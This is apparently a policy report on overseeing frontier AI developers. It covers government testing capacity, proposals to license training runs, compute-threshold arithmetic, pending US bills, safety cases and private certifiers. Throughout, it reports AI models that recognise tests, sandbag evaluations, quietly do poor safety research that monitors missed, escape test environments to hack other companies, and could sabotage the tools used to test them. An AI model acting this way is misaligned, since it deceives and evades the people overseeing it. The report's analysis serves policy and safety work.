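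An outside tester could easily miss a difference of this size. By the usual statistical standards, the tester would need roughly 490 independent items in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. AISI had earlier tested whether four older models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused openly. Those results don't conflict with OpenAI's, because the models were different.

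Insiders also have far more material to search. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests, an automated first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, far more than AISI's 122 runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely as an agent, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only during that later use.

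But there is much that developers themselves do not know. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's poor work on safety research. The company knew that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful results, but could not find the exact cause. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI made its discovery seven weeks after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to its partners.

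### Which remedies would help

A legal right of access would prevent gaps like the one over Mythos 5.1, and it could cover training records, which AISI lacked when it investigated Mythos 5. But companies might then share only what the law required. In the July investigation, Anthropic and AISI exchanged findings freely and agreed that a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting a minimum and leaving room for broader agreements. Even with a legal right of access, testers could not stop a model from recognising a test.

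The Institute for Security and Technology would rely less on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. One advantage is that a model's real work is harder to mistake for a test. But the supervisor would have to watch continuously, which would take more staff than a testing laboratory needs.

Better pay would be cheap compared with the other costs of supervision. Fifty specialists at £300,000 each would cost £15 million a year, less than a quarter of AISI's 2025 budget. But a salary could not match shares in a fast-growing company, and ministers may dislike paying officials much more than they earn themselves. Secondments, in which a company lends staff to the government or the government lends staff to a company, are a faster way to bring in recent knowledge of how models are trained. They also raise the risk of regulatory capture, so secondees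 should help design tests but not judge the company they came from or will return to.

Governments could also use experts they already pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments of frontier models, because the National Security Agency both helps set the threshold and applies it. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Their checks would lengthen each review, and experience in cybersecurity would not necessarily make them good at judging whether a model is deceiving its testers.

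Shared public computers would let testers run large experiments without using a developer's machines, where the company might see their questions. But if the testers also held the model weights, those computers would become an attractive target for thieves. Testers could avoid this risk by examining the most sensitive models at the developer's offices, but they would then depend on the company's equipment.

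Testers already need AI to help review transcripts because no team of people could read millions of them. AISI used automated scanning to search the July runs and Anthropic's Opus 5 to run its 100 scenarios, including those that tested Opus 5 itself. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a misaligned model could sabotage the tools meant to test it, and that developers have already used two models to help debug their own evaluations. Testers can reduce this risk by using a reviewing model from another company and having people check a random sample of its work. IAPS also wants developers to keep models' reasoning readable, since much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading it.

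Governments can also make the developer argue that its model is safe, through a safety case like those California requires for driverless cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers should assume a system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. A safety case uses the developer's knowledge and exposes its assumptions, but governments still need people who can find the weak points. Critics of safety cases in other industries say these cases can create false confidence because they are so hard to review well.

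The simplest argument in a safety case is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This argument depends on low scores in tests of dangerous abilities, and a low score proves little if the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, points out that the European code of practice requires developers to minimise this risk and leave a safety margin. One way to check for sandbagging is to train a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its scores jump. A government tester would need the model's weights or the developer's help to do this.

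## Proposals to license the training of frontier models

Government testers usually receive a model when its developer has nearly finished it. Some researchers and legislators want officials involved earlier, and would require a company to accept supervision or obtain a licence before starting a large training run. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a law, but by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed several bills that would do part of this.

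### Wills's ban and its predecessors

Wills proposes that legislators ban companies from training frontier models above a set amount of compute unless they submit to supervision. A supervised developer would send officials regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. Officials could request more information about anything that worried them, and could observe internal meetings. They would also learn about unannounced capabilities and how the developer's staff used AI.

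At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills's longer paper, as quoted in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, proposes letting them also prohibit or undo a deployment.

Licensing the developer rather than each training run would work more like a bank's charter than a drug's approval. A bank needs permission to operate but not to make each loan. Officials would therefore not have to judge a model that did not yet exist. But a developer could begin a risky run at any time, and officials would have to find grounds for stopping it. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners found it hard to establish grounds for intervening. If each run needed its own licence, the developer would have to persuade officials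 to approve it before starting.

Researchers proposed licences for frontier AI well before the current bills. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, recommended that governments begin with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and write detailed rules as officials learn. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to require a licence for every training run above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing the risks.

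When these researchers wrote, the danger from training was mostly a prediction. Models have since broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. The law has changed less. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a thorough American system for tracking and licensing these models would almost certainly need new legislation. The June 2026 export controls showed that officials could block a release without new legislation, but did not show that they could license training.

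### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Two other bills take different approaches.

| Bill | Main requirement | What officials could stop |
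|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Large developers register and follow published safety plans; the largest also hire licensed verifiers | Development, internal use or release that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models obtain approval before release | The release of a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Advanced models undergo evaluations | Dangerous models |
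| AI Kill Switch Act | Large providers keep the ability to shut their models down | The use of a model after an incident |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Developers obtain a permit to work on "advanced" AI | Work without a permit |

The Ban Superintelligence Act comes closest to a training licence. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence with complete access to developers' data centres and digital systems. The department's head would decide what counts as "advanced", and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The bill's backers include Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Democrats will soon control Congress, but it is unclear whether the party's moderates will support the bill.

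The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Under the July text, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate such a model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

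Officials would have no stated power to refuse a complete statement, so the registration requirement only resembles a licence to train. The developer would give its name, addresses, owners and contacts, but no information about the training run. A developer that failed to register would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, so a large developer could easily afford the penalty.

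The bill's emergency powers are much stronger. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. "Imminent" includes a "present" risk as well as an impending one, so a Secretary might argue that any foreseeable and material danger qualifies.

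If the Secretary issued a provisional order on 1 March, the developer could ask for a hearing until 11 March. The Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The order would lapse by 15 April unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

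These rules would correct several faults of the June controls, which had no end date and offered no hearing. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill a similar takedown could still end without a judge deciding whether it was lawful. The bill would also stop officials from using other laws to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as the risk of foreign military use that Howard Lutnick named in June.

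Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). They introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a provider to restrict or shut down a model after an incident. A provider that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

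The Act would do little to regulate training. It applies only to companies that offer the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would not cover a model that a developer kept for itself. Its definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens in "structured testing". OpenAI's models escaped during a test, and lawyers could argue about whether the test was still going on after the models reached the internet.

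In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were also discussing a compromise that might let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, added that the draft would override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act's July text would have blocked new state duties on similar subjects, but Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three bills they examined in December would override stronger state laws. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

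### Why release is too late

A developer can use a model to build the next one long before the public sees it. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI reported in November that, of the research tasks given to its agents in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents had completed an estimated 46 per cent without help, up from 23 per cent in March.

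These are the companies' own estimates, and Anthropic's relies on ratings by its own models. Success also varied widely by task, with OpenAI's agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent when writing code that serves models to users. Even so, if a supervisor waits until a model is released, the model's predecessor may already have helped to design it and monitor its training. If the predecessor had a hidden fault, such as the poor safety research that OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra, it could have weakened the checks that the supervisor relies on.

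This is mainly an argument for supervising how developers use models internally. During pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text and takes no actions. The danger grows when the developer trains it to use tools through reinforcement learning, or gives it real work. But internal use can begin gradually, with no clear date for an inspection. A company must plan and pay for a large training run in advance, so a licence at the start of the run gives officials a definite time to set conditions for everything that follows.

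### What a compute threshold counts and misses

Engineers often estimate the compute for pre-training with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to improve it takes about four more. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active ones.

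Take a model with 500 billion (5 × 10^11) active parameters and 50 trillion (5 × 10^13) tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

If the run lasts 90 days at an even pace, it uses about 1.67 × 10^24 FLOP a day. It reaches the European Union's threshold of 10^25 at the end of day 6 and the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 at the end of day 60. The developer can calculate this before the run starts, so a licensing law could require an application in advance.

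The count becomes less reliable after pre-training. If the developer stops pre-training on day 57, at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and then uses 6 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.01 × 10^26. A law that counted only pre-training would not cover the model, but the FRONTIER Act would count the later stages too. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) goes further and recommends counting all the compute a developer uses to make a model, because a narrow definition is easy to exploit.

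Reinforcement learning also doesn't fit the formula well, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. If the developer keeps one answer in ten, generating all ten takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, and training on that token takes another six. The formula would count only the six training operations out of 26, or less than a quarter.

Better algorithms could also let capable models fall below the threshold. If they halved the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, a developer could match a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year later using 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover the newer model. The training total also leaves out the compute a model uses after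 training, although a finished model can often do more when it has longer to work on a problem.

For these reasons, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold only to select training runs for closer scrutiny. A large run deserves attention because it may produce dangerous abilities, but the number of operations cannot show whether it has.

### How a conditional training licence could work

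A training licence could combine parts of these bills with features of older permits. For the 90-day run above, it might follow this timetable:

| Time | What the developer does | What the supervisor decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days before the run | Registers the run and submits a safety case | Whether to grant the licence, and on what conditions |
| Day 6 (10^25 FLOP) | Reports progress and shows that its logs are complete | Whether the run matches the plan |
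| Day 60 (10^26 FLOP) | Pauses and tests for agreed dangerous abilities | Whether the run may continue |
| Day 90 (1.5 × 10^26 FLOP) | Finishes pre-training and asks to begin training with tools | What the model may connect to |
| Before internal use | Proposes the first users and tasks | Who may use the model, and for what |
| One year after the licence begins | Applies for renewal | Whether internal use may continue |

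To register a training run, the developer would state the planned compute, the location of the computers and who is responsible for the run. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement would cover only the company. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) treats registration of frontier models as legal infrastructure on which governments can develop rules later. Registration would be useful even if officials never refused an application, because they would know which runs were under way.

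A developer seeking a licence to train a model would have to make its safety case before the finished model exists, so it could not rely on the model's test scores. It could argue instead that the weights would be hard to steal, that the unfinished model could not reach outside systems, and that staff would test for certain abilities before giving the model tools. Officials could check much of this by inspecting the computers and trying to break in. They could refuse a licence for poor security without predicting how the model would behave.

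Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so they can pause and resume without losing much work. If the computers cost $2 million a day, a five-day pause would cost $10 million, or less if the developer used them for something else. The run should stay paused at day 60 until the supervisor approves it, since otherwise officials who are too busy to respond would give permission by default. The supervisor should also have to decide by a deadline and give reasons for a refusal, so that an understaffed agency could not hold up a run indefinitely.

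Internal deployment might begin with a small group of staff and no access for the model to the company's training code. The supervisor could then allow more users and riskier tasks as evidence accumulated. A sensible early condition would bar the model from monitoring its own training or testing its successor unless people or a different model check the work.

**Incidents.** The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days, a sixth of the length of this run. A training licence should use the shorter limit and cover incidents during tests, when some of the worst known cases have happened.

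Officials could suspend the training run if the developer broke a condition, if a test revealed one of the agreed dangers, or if the developer withheld information, as California can for driverless cars. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order would suit urgent cases, because the developer would get a hearing soon afterwards.

The licence would last one year, covering one training run and internal use of the model for the rest of that year. Because the developer would still have the weights after the licence expired, the licence would have to specify what happens to them. For example, it could require the developer to keep them encrypted and unused until it obtains a new licence.

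### Whether officials could judge an application

Critics can fairly object that, without agreed measures of safety, a regulator might approve everything or refuse runs arbitrarily. The timetable above avoids part of this problem, because inspectors can already verify security, record-keeping and limits on access. The problem remains at day 60, when officials have to interpret test results. They could agree with the developer in advance on which results would stop the run, but a dangerous model that recognised the tests might still pass them. A licence would therefore be better at controlling theft and careless internal use than at controlling a model that deceived its developer.

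Officials would also depend on the developer for most of their information, although penalties for false statements would discourage it from leaving things out. Wills thinks agencies could attract good specialists without matching industry salaries, because some people want to serve the public and make important decisions. AISI's success in recruiting on lower pay supports this, but experts in training models are scarcer than experts in testing them. If the developer did not understand a result, the supervisor would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

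Regulatory capture would remain a risk even if the agency rotated its staff, as bank supervisors can. Licensing also gives officials who approve a training run a reason to defend that decision later. A different team, with the power to overrule them, could make the decision at the day-60 checkpoint. Wills also warns that an agency's remit may grow, which would burden companies and distract staff from the most serious risks.

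### Incumbents, leaks and foreign competition

Licences tend to favour established companies. A high compute threshold would spare most small firms, since a training run of 10^26 FLOP is very expensive. It would not help a new company trying to reach the frontier, the kind of competitor incumbents have most reason to fear. The government could reduce the incumbents' advantage by charging fees according to revenue, publishing model safety cases and giving every applicant the same deadlines.

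Legislators can make exemptions for smaller companies too generous. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company counts as a "large" developer only if it has both revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. A company that had raised $5 billion from investors but had no revenue would not qualify, even if it trained one of the most capable models. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to register or send officials regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

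Wills acknowledges that a supervisor with access to trade secrets would attract hackers. The supervisor could reduce this risk by leaving the weights and training code at the developer's offices and storing only its own test questions and results.

The objection about foreign competition depends on how long officials take. In the example, a five-day pause would lengthen pre-training by less than 6 per cent, and the supervisor could review the application while the developer prepared the run. A year-long refusal, however, could give a foreign rival time to catch up, and might do little for safety if the rival then trained an equally dangerous model without oversight. Strict security conditions would protect American developers' lead as well as the public by making it harder for foreign governments to steal model weights.

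Developers could also move their training abroad. Congress could respond by applying the licence to any company that sells frontier models in the United States, wherever it trains them. But inspectors would need another government's cooperation to visit data centres abroad, a problem the European AI Office already has with those in the United States.

### American constitutional and administrative law

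Opponents would probably challenge a licence under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence, but the court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case. A training run is a computation inside a data centre, so a licence to train would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing weights. The developer could reply that it trains a model in order to produce speech, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

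The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security impose penalties after an agency hearing. A developer might challenge such a penalty by citing *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the government seeks a civil penalty. The FRONTIER Act would require the Attorney General to go to court to collect a penalty, which is slower but safer from this challenge.

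An agency could not simply create a training licence under an older law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. Congress must also give the agency some principle to follow. The Ban Superintelligence Act would let the new department's head define "advanced" AI, which would give opponents an obvious ground for a legal challenge. A bill that named the dangers to consider, as the FRONTIER Act does, would be easier to defend.

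It would also be hard to keep the rules up to date. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes legal obstacles to changing regulatory definitions quickly. One is the end of *Chevron* deference in 2024. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but judges now decide the best reading themselves. Agencies must also usually publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write their first regulations, long enough for a developer to complete two 90-day training runs. Congress could reduce the problem by putting broad aims and clear powers in the statute and letting supervisors set the technical conditions in each licence.

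### Disclosure, rules for companies and private certifiers

Disclosure laws are the cheapest alternative to licensing. California and New York already have them, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. Their main advantage is that officials do not have to be the best judges of a model. Once a developer publishes its safety plan and test results, rivals, researchers, insurers and customers can all look for mistakes. Amazon, not a government tester, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials can also enforce the promises a developer publishes, and the July FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million a day for knowingly misleading statements in their reports on new models.

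Disclosure makes the most sense if the evidence is too weak to justify stopping anyone. It would also produce records that a later licensing agency would need. But developers can remove trade secrets and security details from their reports, and these may be the parts that matter most. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. If a report revealed a serious danger during training, officials would need some other power to stop the run.

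A company could avoid a compute count by dividing its training into stages or changing a model a little each day, but it could not avoid the company-wide rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour in this way. Supervisors could also look at security, staff incentives and internal use together. These rules are compatible with a licence, since Wills's supervisors would watch the whole company once its training had crossed the threshold. However, a careful company can still start a dangerous project, so the rules would need an additional condition for the largest runs if the government wanted a chance to object before they began.

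Private certification would suit a government that cannot hire enough experts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers on a voluntary basis. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could pay industry salaries and change their methods without waiting for a new regulation. Officials would judge a few certifiers, which may be easier than judging every model. Hadfield also supports "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete under government oversight.

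The protection from lawsuits is the most doubtful part of Ball's scheme. A developer that no longer fears being sued over misuse has less reason to prevent it, so the certificate's requirements would have to be strict enough to compensate for the weaker incentive. Participation is also voluntary, and a company with poor safeguards might prefer the risk of a lawsuit to an inspection.

The FRONTIER Act would make private review compulsory for the largest developers. Licensed verifiers would assess each company, including its internal use of models, at least every six months and would see unredacted records. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has also set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

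The bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they were careless. Without this protection, most firms might refuse the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. The main penalty for poor work would be losing their licence, which officials must revoke if a verifier approved models that prove inadequately safe and did not warn of the problem. That penalty may come too late, because the models have to fail first. Developers would also choose their own verifiers, so they could look for a lenient one, much as Countrywide chose its banking regulator. Officials could prevent this by assigning a verifier to each developer and changing it every few years.
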